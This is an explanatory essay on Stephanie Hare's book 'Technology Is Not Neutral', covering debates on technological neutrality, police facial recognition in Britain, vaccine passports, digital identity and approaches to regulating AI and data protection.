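# Stephanie Hare on Why Technology Is Not Neutral and How AI Should Be Regulated

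## Stephanie Hare's career and the argument of Technology Is Not Neutral

Stephanie Hare is an American-born researcher, broadcaster and author who lives in London and works on technology, politics and history. She co-presents *AI Decoded*, a weekly BBC television programme on artificial intelligence (AI). Her first book, *Technology Is Not Neutral: A Short Guide to Technology Ethics*, came out in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

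Hare defines technology ethics as the question of how to maximise the benefits and minimise the harms of any tool or process that people fund, build or use. She said in October 2025, on the SuperDataScience podcast episode *Global Issues Accelerated by AI (with Solutions)*, that she had kept this question on a card on her desk for several years. Her book opposes the neutrality thesis, a view common in the technology industry that a technology carries no values of its own, so praise and blame belong only to its users.

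### Career

According to her biography page, Hare studied French and history at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, including a year at the Sorbonne. She then took a master's degree in international relations at the London School of Economics (LSE). She gave the dates of her later career in *Technology is Not Neutral*, a March 2022 talk that shares her book's title. She joined the consultancy Accenture in 2000 and stayed three years, two of them writing code. Her two weeks of training there did not cover ethics. She left for a doctorate at the LSE and a fellowship at Oxford, then spent five years as a political risk analyst at Oxford Analytica. In 2015 she moved to the data-analysis company Palantir, and in early 2017 she returned to Accenture to direct research on cybersecurity. She began the book in 2019, newly independent and no longer under any non-disclosure agreement.

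Hare's doctorate explains more about the book than her technology jobs do. Hare (2008), in *Duty, death and the Republic*, traced the career of Maurice Papon, a French official who helped detain and deport Jews from the Gironde during the Second World War, later ran the Paris police, and was convicted of crimes against humanity in 1998. She interviewed Papon on and off for about three years, starting when he was 93. He defended himself by saying he had followed orders. Hare told Tarran (2023), in *I’m way more into prevention than cure*, that engineers often offer a version of this defence, saying that the specification came from above or that the boss or the investors wanted it. A second prompt for the book was Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of files from the US National Security Agency, which showed her how closely American technology companies worked with government surveillance. When colleagues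 told her that business stays out of politics, she practised the reply that later went into the book. She told Breslin and Breslin (2023), in *Stephanie Hare*, that declaring yourself neutral is already a political statement.

Hare acknowledges that her own record is imperfect and places herself in "the grey zone". When she worked at Palantir's London office, she did not know about the company's work for the US immigration enforcement agency.

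### How the book argues

Hare stages the first chapter as a debate between two teams and says she cares more about making readers work out a position than about winning them over. On the side of neutrality, she quotes Garry Kasparov, the former chess champion, who wrote in 2019 that technology is "agnostic" and amplifies the people who use it. He compares ethical AI to ethical electricity. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, compares machine learning to a steel mill. Some steel goes into incubators for babies and some into guns, and society must decide which uses to allow. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, appears on both sides of the debate. He said after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 that no platform is neutral, but by August he was saying that technology isn't good or bad.

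Among those who argue that technology is not neutral, the researcher Kate Crawford points out that choosing a dataset, or choosing not to audit an algorithm, is a design decision, and that one group usually uses the resulting technology on another. Caroline Criado Perez's *Invisible Women* shows that designers take a man's body as the standard, even making phones too big for most women's hands. Business of Software's *Book Review* quotes Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web: "As we are designing the system, we are designing society." Hare at first leaned towards the view that technology is neutral, but says the research changed her mind.

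Hare makes her argument most clearly in a 2022 interview, *Are new technologies simply tools, or are they inherently imbued with values?* She says that before anyone uses a technology, other people have already decided, according to their values, whether to fund it, why and how to build it, and whom to exclude from the process. Those who consider technology neutral leave out these decisions because they start with how it is used.

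The chapter then turns from intention to impact, comparing two animals. A chimpanzee that hunts with a spear uses a tool intelligently, while a hermit crab carries another creature's shell because its genes lead it to. According to Sophie Taylor's review for the LSE, Hare concludes that the crab is not responsible for what it does and that its use of the shell is neutral. The example supports her argument less than it seems to. It shows that responsibility requires an agent capable of intelligent choice, which a defender of neutrality would happily accept, since on that view too the shell is only a shell. The example does let Hare rule out one excuse, because engineers, unlike crabs, cannot claim that they had no choice.

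Hare defines technology broadly enough to include kitchen forks and forms of government. To keep the book manageable, she focuses on what she calls the "grey space", meaning technologies that change how people understand the world, such as information and communication technologies. She says the fork and the wheel do not alter the experience of being human in the same way. She illustrates the idea with a 1999 interview in which the broadcaster Jeremy Paxman treated the internet as one more way of delivering content and the musician David Bowie insisted that it would change everything. Hare has some sympathy with Paxman because she thinks most people cannot see what such a technology is doing while it is still new.

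### The neutrality thesis at its strongest

Kasparov and Vogels assert neutrality more than they argue for it, and philosophers seldom argue for it either. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, names one clear exception, Joseph Pitt, who in 2014 took up the slogan that people, not guns, do the killing. Heyndels reduces Pitt's case to two premises:

1. A technological artifact (a made object, such as a gun or a bridge) embodies moral values only if someone can identify those values empirically in the artifact.
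2. Nobody can identify moral values empirically in an artifact.

It follows that no artifact does or could embody moral values. The argument is appealing. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of the kind that moves people to act, and the parts of a rifle, such as its barrel, spring and screws, can't endorse anything. Pitt adds that even if artifacts did contain values, identifying them would be so hard that the claim would mean very little.

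Heyndels disputes the second premise but not the first. Heyndels says a value is what people endorse, such as fairness or loyalty, not their act of endorsing it, so Pitt's definition assumes his conclusion. More importantly, a purely physical description leaves out what makes an object an artifact, which is that somebody made it to do something. For example, some city benches have spikes to keep homeless people from lying down. A description of the metal would not mention homeless people, but any explanation of the spikes' purpose must. Investigators can use ordinary evidence to establish what an artifact is for, and in doing so they also identify the value it embodies. Because Pitt claims that artifacts *cannot* embody values, one such bench is enough to refute him, even though other artifacts, such as hammers, may be neutral.

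The historian Melvin Kranzberg had taken a different view in 1986: "Technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral." He explained that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and have different results in different settings. Pitt could agree with that explanation, but Eric Schatzberg finds a bolder claim in Kranzberg's statement. In *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel, 2018), he argues that technology is a form of human action rather than a collection of objects, and that human action is full of values, both good and evil.

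On that reading, Kranzberg disputes Pitt's assumption that a judgement about technology is a judgement about artifacts. He does not dispute either of the two premises that rest on it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "technology" covers. Pitt elsewhere defined it as "humanity at work", which he could hardly call value-free, so it is hard to tell how far apart the two men are.

Hare, who counts processes as technology, agrees with Kranzberg that technology is not neutral. Her point about funding and design decisions is convincing if technology includes the funding and the designing. It does not refute Pitt's narrower thesis, because he can reply that those values belong to the funders and designers rather than to the technology they produce. To answer him, she needs an example like Heyndels's bench.

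Hare may not need to refute Pitt for her practical purpose, though. Even if Pitt is right that all the values are in people, designers, investors and executives are people too, and nothing in Pitt's argument moves the blame from them to the customer. So the second half of the neutrality thesis, that praise and blame belong *only* to users, does not follow from the first. Vogels's appeal to society's choices depends on that second half. Tim Cook, the head of Apple, rejected it in a 2019 speech, arguing that whoever builds a "chaos factory" has to answer for the chaos. Drone Wars' *Book Review* (2022) treats this speech as the decisive point in Hare's chapter.

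### Six branches of philosophy and one camera

Readers who accept that makers share responsibility still need a way to judge a particular product. Hare points out that most staff in American technology companies' ethics programmes have never taken a philosophy class, whereas every pupil in France has to pass philosophy to finish school. As a remedy, she proposes treating philosophy as a Swiss army knife with six blades, one of which is ethics, and using another blade when ethics alone doesn't settle a question.

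Hare (2022), in *Technology is Not Neutral*, organises the chapter on facial recognition around one question for each branch. Take a shop that mounts a camera over its door, with software that compares every face with a list of suspected shoplifters. Her questions then go roughly like this:

- Metaphysics: what is this thing? It looks like an ordinary security camera, but it takes a measurement of each visitor's body and checks it against a database. Hare would also have the shop settle here what the system is for and what is out of scope.
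- Epistemology: how can anyone learn about it? Shoppers know what the shop and its supplier choose to tell them, unless somebody independent gets to test the system.
- Logic: how do we know what we think we know? Suppose 10,000 people come in each week, ten of them on the list, and the software catches all ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. That makes about ten false alarms, so half the people whom staff stop are innocent, although the error rate sounded tiny.
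- Political philosophy: what does it do to power? The shop writes the list. The shopper cannot see it and may have no way off it. Hare notes that surveillance at work runs the same way: managers watch workers, and workers never watch executives.
- Aesthetics: what is it like to experience? Most people will walk under the camera and feel nothing at all, which is part of the trouble. The person whom a guard stops at the door will feel it a good deal.
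- Ethics: is it a good thing or a bad thing? By now this means setting the thefts prevented against the innocent people stopped and everyone else measured, and asking whether a less intrusive method would do.

The order of the questions helps because working through the first five identifies particular facts to find out, whereas people who start with the last tend to argue from a general feeling about cameras. The toolkit has no rule for weighing the answers. Hare acknowledges that "Maximise benefits, minimise harms" is a utilitarian formula, and Business of Software raises the usual worry that a product good for 80 per cent of humanity leaves out 1.6 billion people. Hare accepts that some harm will occur, but asks that people choose it knowingly, with those affected taking part in the decision and able to consent. Her condition concerns only how the decision is made, so the minority can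 still be outvoted.

### A culture, and an oath that nobody enforces

Hare had planned to end the book with a list of proposals to analyse. She dropped the plan when she decided that technology ethics is a "wicked problem", a term for problems such as climate change that have many causes and no single solution, and where each attempted solution can create new problems. Since people still have to keep acting on such problems, she argues for building a culture rather than looking for a fix. Her model is a North Sea oil rig, where even the most junior worker, on their first day, must speak up about a hazard. She has nothing against checklists, but objects when one team fills one in every quarter and everyone else thinks that excuses them from responsibility.

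The book's last section asks whether technologists need a Hippocratic oath, the promise many doctors make on entering the profession. Hare is interested in how the medical profession rewrote its oath and rethought its training after the Second World War, in response to a special Nuremberg trial of doctors who had taken part in Nazi murder. She would like technologists to promise first to do no harm, and then to maximise benefits and minimise harms. She considers the second promise more realistic. She told SuperDataScience that she likes the idea of an oath "precisely because it isn't enforceable". She sees taking an oath as part of joining a community, unlike getting a driving licence, which the state can take away, and she does not want a world in which nobody may write code without a certificate.

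Chinmayi Sharma, a professor at Fordham University, wants more than this. In an interview for Fordham, she argues for mandatory ethical standards for AI engineers, like those for doctors, lawyers and accountants.

Some of Hare's own evidence supports Sharma. The Nuremberg doctors belonged to one of the most trusted professions, and Papon to a civil service with a strong sense of duty. In late 2023 Hare told Carnegie Council's *Keeping Tech Ethics Grounded* that relying on voluntary principles, guidelines and ethics committees for AI "does not work", and compared them to an umbrella in a hurricane. It is hard to see why an unenforceable oath would work better. Her best reply would be that the law holds a company liable after the damage, while an oath might stop an engineer beforehand. But when Tarran asked what it would take to build a culture of technology ethics, she said accountability,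 above all for executives who currently risk little worse than a rich retirement. If she is right, that culture depends on enforcement more than her case for the oath allows.

### Reception

The *Financial Times* named the book one of its best summer books of 2022, and the newspaper's readers chose it as one of the best of the year so far. It is on the syllabus at Harvard Law School, according to the Law Society of Scotland's short biography, *Dr Stephanie Hare*. Hare says companies have brought her in to train staff and talk to boards, and that she has used the book to teach classes around the world.

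Taylor, a former digital ethics consultant then studying digital sociology at Edinburgh, wrote the most searching review. Taylor praises the book as an introduction for newcomers and finds the six branches its most useful part, but objects to what Hare builds around them.

One objection is that the grey space has no clear boundary. Taylor says that forks and wheels have shaped people's ideas of time, culture and family, and that early computing machinery ran on wheels. Hare claimed only a difference of degree, and a short book has to leave things out, but Taylor still has the stronger argument. Hare could give up the boundary without weakening her main argument, that values enter a technology when it is funded and designed, because that applies to forks as well as phones.

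Taylor also complains that Hare asks where to draw the line and then declines to say. Hare offers ways to think about how to draw it, how to test it, and who decides when somebody has crossed it. Drone Wars, a campaign group, defends this restraint, arguing that settling those questions is itself a matter of ethics. Hare goes further, saying that a book that told readers what is ethical would be "an absolute failure", since each generation redraws the line. That seems a fair defence of a textbook, but it is less help to a product manager who has to decide soon, and Hare herself says that people who build things eventually "have to make a call". Her most practical advice to them came later, in the interview with Tarran, where she agreed that teams should record what they considered and why, so that later critics can at least see that they cared.

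The two reviews disagree about how Hare treats power. Taylor thinks she overlooks the existing relations of power that determine who gets to draw the line. Drone Wars lists among her conclusions that facial recognition is inseparable from the exercise of power, and a whole section of her chapter on facial recognition deals with the subject. Taylor overstates the criticism but is justified in asking for methods. Taylor points to *Design Justice* and *Data Feminism*, which advise readers on how to challenge power, whereas Hare mostly teaches them to notice it.

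The book also gives no guidance on ethics washing, the practice of advertising ethical commitments instead of changing anything. Hare offered a good test nearly two years after publication, when she told Carnegie Council that people who are promised "guardrails" should ask whether those guardrails would let them sue anyone.

The weakest reply is to Taylor's last complaint, that the outlook is Western and that China appears mainly as a threat. Hare says she wanted a global book, and that a reader should ask how someone from a Chinese, Russian or Peruvian tradition would approach a problem. She has also asked whether people in Peru or Kenya would frame the risks of AI as English speakers do. These are the right questions, but asking them is no substitute for reporting what people in those places think, and her pandemic case study is about Britain.

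Hare is a fairly severe critic of her own book. By October 2025 she was calling it a "historical artifact". She told SuperDataScience that it has nothing on generative AI and covers AI as a whole only cursorily, though Breslin and Breslin had told law librarians two years earlier that it discusses AI at length. It also leaves out climate and the environment, which she could hardly believe and put down to having written the book locked in her flat during a pandemic. The third chapter might need updating because of the British government's new plans for digital identity. The opening had also dated. It starts with Twitter's removal of Donald Trump in January 2021 and the question of whether a company should silence an elected leader, but in Trump's second term, she said, it was liberals who were being cancelled. She and her publisher had discussed a new introductory chapter, but she thought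 it was still too soon to write one.

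## Facial recognition, vaccine passports and digital identity

Hare follows her book's chapter on facial recognition with one on the apps that governments offered during Covid-19, called "Pandemic? There's an app for that". She had already written newspaper columns about facial recognition in 2018 and 2019, and in 2021 she wrote one about vaccine passports. Digital identity, which the British government took up in 2025, raises the same questions as these two technologies: who may ask people to prove something about themselves, and what happens to anyone who doesn't want to.

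### From face to officer

In live facial recognition, a camera, often on a police van, films people as they walk by. Software finds each face in the picture and turns it into a template, a list of numbers calculated so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. It then compares the template with those of everyone on a watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold the police set beforehand, the system sends an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. If no score passes, the Metropolitan Police's system deletes the template immediately, according to the press summary of the High Court of Justice's *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026).

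A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more people who are not wanted. Wilding (2026) reports in *The rise of facial recognition policing* that tests have repeatedly shown that, at low thresholds, the software wrongly matches women and people of colour more often than others.

Retrospective facial recognition uses a stored image, such as a CCTV still. Police can compare it with the more than 19 million custody photographs in the police national database, and the search returns a list of possible matches. In a live deployment, an officer can check a match against the person in front of them, but after a retrospective search, the police may not see the suspect until the arrest.

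The shop camera's problem with false alerts gets worse when wanted people are rarer. Suppose a million people pass the cameras, 100 of them are on the watchlist, and the software spots 90. If it wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, it produces about 1,000 false alerts, and only 8 per cent of its alerts are right. But BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports a far lower rate for the Met, 0.0003 per cent of more than three million faces. At that rate the same crowd would produce three false alerts, and 97 per cent of alerts would be right. False alerts are therefore a much weaker argument against the Met's live cameras today than against a system with a loose threshold.

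### What Hare objected to

Hare's early arguments were mostly about what data the state and companies were collecting, and on whose authority. Slaughter and Hare (2018) argued that storing people's biometric data "fundamentally changes the relationship between citizen and state". As an example, they cited the phrase "unconvicted persons", which Amber Rudd, a former home secretary, used for people who had once been presumed innocent.

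In a 2019 talk that Adams reports in *Sacrificing Freedom in the Name of Safety*, Hare called biometric data "its own special case" because somebody can take it without a person's consent or even knowledge. At the time, the tax authority held voice data on seven million taxpayers, and the police held about ten million facial images, with no legal basis according to Hare.

The cameras at King's Cross in London, the subject of one of her 2019 columns, fit that description. A private developer, Argent, used facial recognition on visitors to its estate between 2016 and 2018. Prospect recounts that the Met at first denied involvement, then admitted in September 2019 that it had supplied images for the database. Argent said it used the system only to help the police prevent and detect crime. That may be true, but it does not explain who authorised the arrangement, and visitors had no way of finding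 out.

Hare called for laws in these years but left open how much they should forbid. In a Lisbon talk in *Human Entities 2019*, Hare (2019) asked what role "if any" biometrics should play and whether regulation could prevent the worst outcomes. She was firmer by 2022, when she called the consent model "broken" in Oversharing's *Stephanie Hare on the 'wicked problem' of technology ethics* and said that "certain things" should simply not be allowed, though she was talking about online tracking and did not list them. Her model for biometrics was the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which had helped the American Civil Liberties Union sue Clearview AI, a company that built a face database by copying photographs from the internet.

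### If the software never made a mistake

A perfect system would have spared Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker. The Met stopped him near London Bridge in February 2024 after the software matched him to a picture of his brother. He declined to give fingerprints, and officers threatened to arrest him. A perfect system would also have spared Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton. Wilding describes how police arrested him in January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited, and held him in a cell for ten hours before anyone questioned him. When he asked whether the suspect in the picture looked like him, the officers laughed.

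Most of Hare's case would still hold, however. People still could not opt out because, as she writes in the book, you can leave your phone at home but not your face. Power would still be one-sided, since, as she told Oversharing, this is not "equal opportunity surveillance". The police would still choose where to park the van and whose photograph to put on the watchlist, so even a system without errors could affect some groups more than others.

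The argument about the presumption of innocence also holds up, but better in some cases than others. An obvious objection in the case of live cameras is that a police officer on a street corner also looks at everybody, and the software deletes non-matches sooner than the officer forgets them. The best answer is the scale of the surveillance. Wilding imagines fixed cameras in every public space, checking everyone against a list that runs from violent criminals to people with unpaid parking tickets. Such a system becomes more tempting as the software becomes more accurate.

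The argument is stronger against retrospective searches. Choudhury's picture was on the database because police mistook him for a suspect after he was attacked on a night out in 2021. They released him without charge but kept the photograph. A judge had ruled in 2012 that keeping such pictures was unlawful, yet the biometrics commissioner was still complaining about the practice in 2023. People in Choudhury's position really are "unconvicted persons" in Rudd's sense, because an arrest that led to no charge leaves them at greater risk of being arrested again.

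### The police case

Hare told Army Technology that the police want this technology because British forces had lost around 20,000 officers in a decade of austerity while facing terrorism and a knife crime epidemic. A van that finds wanted people in a crowd saves a lot of time. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that live deployments led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, over a quarter of them for offences against women and girls. The force counted ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, so at most about one alert in a hundred was false. By April 2026 the total stood at more than 2,100 arrests, and Mark Rowley, the commissioner, put the previous year's false alerts at 12 in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

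Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would give eight or more out of ten about 5 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent were, the figure drops to about 1 per cent. Black people make up roughly one in seven Londoners, though the Met does not spread its vans evenly across the city. Ten cases are too few to show either that the system is biased or that it is free of bias.

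The evidence on crime itself is thinner. The Met tried fixed cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed them and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent on the previous year. Wilding looked at the figures ward by ward before the pilot's final results came out and found that crime had risen in one of the areas right by the cameras and in three of the six neighbouring wards, so some of it may have moved.

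A trial by rail police in London went worse. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, which led to one false match and no direct arrests. The Met has also claimed that an arrest by traditional methods costs 53.9 per cent more than one using facial recognition, but it counted only officers' hours, not the cost of the technology.

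Public opinion mostly favours police use of facial recognition. UnHerd (2026) reports surveys in which few people are completely opposed, large majorities support its use at riots and football matches, and a slight majority say cameras in their local high street would make them feel safer. About a third also say they would be unlikely to attend a protest or picket line where the police were using it. In August, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reported polling in which most Londoners had concerns. These findings are compatible, since people can support using the technology to catch rapists without supporting every use.

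Retrospective searches get far less attention, though they have grown faster. Wilding counts 3,360 searches of the police national database in 2014, nearly 20,000 in 2021 and 85,000 in 2022, after a software upgrade. By 2026 forces were running more than 25,000 a month. Forces knew about the bias at low thresholds but lobbied to keep using those thresholds because they wanted more possible matches. They argued that human operators would catch the mistakes, but in Choudhury's case the human check failed. The Home Office says it has tested a new algorithm for these searches, found it accurate and unbiased, and will let forces adopt it from 2027.

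### What the High Court decided

In 2020, in a case brought by the campaigner Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken privacy, data protection and equality law in its use of live facial recognition cameras. The force had no clear criteria for whom to put on a watchlist or where to use the cameras. The Met adopted a more detailed policy in September 2024. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged it, arguing that it still left officers too much discretion.

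On 21 April 2026 the High Court of Justice dismissed their claim. The policy allows live facial recognition only at crime and missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations such as those at major events, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Senior officers must authorise each deployment and assess whether it is proportionate. The judges held that these limits together are clear enough to count as law under the European Convention on Human Rights.

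The ruling answers one of Hare's complaints, that the police were using the technology without proper rules, but it does not address much of her argument. The claimants did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate, and they brought no claim under the public sector equality duty. The judges said that the merits of the technology were not their concern, and they refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the cameras could reach and how well they worked. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) also notes how narrow the challenge was. The ruling does not cover retrospective searches or private systems like the one at King's Cross. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that the claimants planned to appeal.

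The ruling also doesn't address who writes the rules. The Met wrote the policy that satisfied the court, but Hare wanted lawmakers to set the rules. The government now largely agrees with her. It consulted from December 2025 to February 2026. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, it promised a statute covering the police and other public bodies, with a new independent watchdog. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Shops and other businesses will get a separate code. This is much more than Hare's 2019 audiences had reason to expect, though the watchdog would hold the power to go to court, whereas the Illinois law lets people sue a company that took their data.

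William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plan but listed many gaps. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. As of 17 November ministers had not yet put the bill before Parliament, but the police have not waited for it. In May the Met used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). The government is paying to triple the number of facial recognition vans, and the Met planned to switch on permanent cameras in Oxford Street in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

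### Vaccine passports and contact-tracing apps

In her 2021 column on vaccine passports, Hare argues that people have no real choice about vaccination if refusing it shuts them out of society. She made a similar argument to Oversharing about delivery workers and drivers who must send their employer a selfie before a shift, saying that having to comply or go unpaid is "not a choice at all".

Hare is right that a vaccine passport puts pressure on people. That alone does not make it wrong, because the state also keeps drunk drivers off the road, and few people object that this leaves them no real choice about staying sober. Whether the pressure is justified must depend on the danger to others, and so on how much vaccination reduces a person's chance of infecting somebody else, which can't be determined from her point about choice.

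The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies data and AI, put that question to a panel of experts in early 2021. The panel concluded that vaccination status was not yet clear evidence of the risk a person posed to others, so a passport scheme was not justified at that point. This supports Hare's conclusion, but for a different reason, which better evidence could have removed.

The degree of exclusion also varied, so Hare's argument fits England's vaccine rule for care home workers well but its Covid pass rather poorly. From mid-December 2021 until late January 2022, nightclubs and large events in England required the pass, but people could show a negative test instead of proof of vaccination. Most care home workers, by contrast, needed the vaccine to keep their jobs from November 2021 until the government withdrew the rule in March 2022.

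Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer found evidence that the pressure worked in some places. They compared six countries that had introduced certificates and found that vaccination rose in France, Italy, Israel and Switzerland, with no clear effect in Germany or Denmark. This suggests that certificates changed people's decisions, as Hare feared, and also that they may have protected some who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated.

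Contact-tracing apps required much less of people. In the version that England and Wales launched in September 2020, phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth when they were near each other. If one owner tested positive and agreed to share the result, the other phones checked their stored codes and warned their owners. The matching took place on the phones, so the government never received a list of who had met whom. An earlier British design, which ministers abandoned that June, would have sent contacts to a central database. The two designs had the same purpose but very different consequences for privacy, which makes them a clear example of Hare's point that values enter a technology through its design.

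John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, whom London Publishing Partnership quotes, thought the book's lesson from these apps was that good intentions often lead to bad results. The British app has a better record than that suggests. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that it had prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections by the end of 2020, depending on the method. Even the lower figure is a large benefit for a voluntary tool that collected little data.

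The Ada Lovelace Institute was more doubtful in 2023. *Lessons from the App Store* reviewed contact-tracing apps and vaccine passports across 34 countries and found that good evidence of their effect on public health was still scarce, partly because governments had not planned how to measure it. This is a problem for Hare and anyone else who wants to maximise benefits and minimise harms, because they have to estimate the benefits. Someone has to arrange to collect the data for that estimate before the launch.

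### Digital identity

In September 2025 Keir Starmer's government announced a digital identity that people would keep on their phones. It would hold their name, date of birth, nationality or residency status, and photograph. By the end of the Parliament, anyone starting a job would need it to prove their right to work. Nearly three million people signed a petition against the plan. In January 2026 ministers dropped the requirement for workers to use the digital identity. Employers would still have to check workers' status electronically, but workers could use other proof, such as a biometric passport.

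Hare remarked that the plan might date her third chapter without saying whether the plan was a good one, so her earlier argument about choice is more useful for assessing it. She told Oversharing that employers often introduce identification technology as voluntary, alongside an older method, until "a line gets crossed" and it becomes mandatory. The British plan has so far gone the other way, from compulsory to optional. By her reasoning, it stays optional only as long as the alternatives work just as well, because a worker whose other documents cause a week's delay may lose the job.

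Photographs link digital identity to Hare's chapter on facial recognition. People gave the government their pictures for passports and immigration papers, and Wilding found that police had been secretly searching both collections for suspects' faces. In the spring of 2026 Parliament was considering a bill that could let police search driving licence photographs in the same way. A digital identity could add another collection, depending on where the government keeps the pictures and whether the law lets police search them.

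## What Hare would regulate, and what the UK and EU have done

Hare's proposals on facial recognition cover one technology, but in October 2025 she gave SuperDataScience a simpler test for technology in general. It starts with listing everything a person could do with a tool, such as a fork. Most people eat with forks, but somebody could also stab you in the hand or neck with one. Under her test, the law should forbid the stabbing without restricting forks, so that people can keep using them for everything else.

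Hare thinks the rules that come out of this exercise should be few enough to remember, like the Ten Commandments, and that everybody should understand them. They should also be easy to enforce, as a ban on stabbing is, because it is normally obvious whether somebody has stabbed you.

In the same answer, Hare rejects the idea that regulation holds back innovation. She says nobody wants to board an aircraft that falls short of safety standards, strap a baby into a substandard car seat, or let a surgeon use untested drugs. She sees this kind of regulation as a way to guarantee a standard and hold people accountable when they fail to meet it.

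### Forks and aircraft

These comparisons lead to different kinds of law. Anyone may make and sell a fork, and the law applies only when somebody misuses it. Aviation rules run to thousands of pages, and a manufacturer has to convince a regulator that an aircraft's design is safe before it can carry paying passengers. A drug company has to run trials before it can sell a medicine.

Jon Krohn, who was interviewing Hare, raised the awkward example of knives, which the UK regulates. British shops may not sell most knives to anyone under 18, and Parliament has banned some types. Hare replied that she thinks about that a lot too. A kitchen knife is as simple as a fork and has as many innocent uses, but knives kill far more people, and a murder conviction comes too late for the victim. So anyone applying the fork test also needs to ask whether the possible harm is serious enough, and punishment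 afterwards inadequate enough, to justify regulating the tool itself.

In 2023, Hare told Tarran that the law regulates some technologies directly, such as nuclear technology and human genetics, and that people need to think about "where does AI fit with that".

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is like a fork in that it has more uses than any regulator could list, most of them harmless. Unlike a fork, it can do things its user didn't make it do. In one of Hare's examples from 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery case, when he was the whistleblower. Whoever typed the question had done nothing wrong, so a rule against misuse would not have applied. The fault lay in the model, and only OpenAI could correct it.

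Medicines are an imperfect comparison too. A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions after years of trials, whereas a general-purpose model has no list of conditions and its maker may replace it within months. Nobody could test the model for everything, but a regulator could still require tests for a few grave dangers. It could also treat a product that uses the model for one purpose, such as screening job applicants, much like a medicine. That would mean some rules for the model and others for its uses, which is more than the fork test allows.

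Regulating only the uses of a technology is also hard to reconcile with the title of Hare's book, *Technology Is Not Neutral*. She criticizes defenders of neutrality for starting with how people use a technology, and a law that covers only uses has the same starting point. The fork is also an odd example, because her book distinguishes forks from the technologies that worry her most.

Hare could answer that the law need not regulate design even though a design may carry values, but then design would be governed only by an oath that nobody enforces. Her writing on data protection shows that, in practice, she has not limited herself to regulating uses.

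### What went wrong with the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, when the UK was still a member. Eighteen months later, Hare wrote in a Guardian column, *These new rules were meant to protect our privacy. They don’t work* (2019), that the law was failing. Her main complaint was that websites made it easy to click "I consent" and tedious to refuse, so people were now, she wrote, "forced to participate in our own privacy violation". The law also let people find out what data a company held on them and ask for its deletion, but they had to do the work themselves, and most never did.

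Hare also found the regulators inconsistent. France's regulator ruled that secondary schools could not use facial recognition, but did not challenge the government's plan to use it in a compulsory national digital identity programme. She wanted companies to collect data only from people who opted in. She ended by calling for a bill of rights for the age of AI, and cited Edward Snowden's view that the law should cover the collection of data, not only its protection afterwards.

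The GDPR is close to what the fork test recommends, because it governs what people do with personal data, whatever technology they use. Hare's remedy, privacy as the default setting, is a rule about design, so here she would regulate the fork. She has a good reason, since a default protects people who have no time to protect themselves. But the GDPR already had an article requiring data protection by default, so part of the problem she described was a failure to enforce the law rather than a gap in it.

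Enforcement became her main concern. She told Tarran that no company had ever received the full fine under the GDPR and that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, was famous for letting companies off with less than half the original penalty. In 2019, for example, the regulator announced a £183 million fine for British Airways, and a year later it reduced the fine to £20 million. The largest GDPR fine up to that time, €1.2 billion for Meta in May 2023, was about 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue, and the law allows up to 4 per cent.

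That autumn she argued that regulators should go beyond fines and impose restrictions that affect a company's business model, according to the Association of Nordic Engineers' *How can we hold tech accountable?* (2023). Regulators already had the power under the GDPR to do something like this, but they seldom used it. Italy's data protection authority had used it that spring to keep ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks, until OpenAI made changes.

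In the same interview, Hare praised the GDPR for bringing clarity to the market, a much less critical view than the one in her column. She may have meant that companies now knew what the law permitted, even if it did little for the public. But her 2019 account of regulators reaching different answers on facial recognition makes it doubtful that companies did know.

Hare told Tarran that she was "weirdly more optimistic" about lawsuits. In court a claimant has to show harm, and the company may have to disclose its datasets and explain how its algorithms work. Of her two examples, Hood's case never went to trial, but copyright claims went further. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Thousands of authors could share the cost of a class action, which a single person with a damaged reputation can't do.

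### The British approach and the case for it

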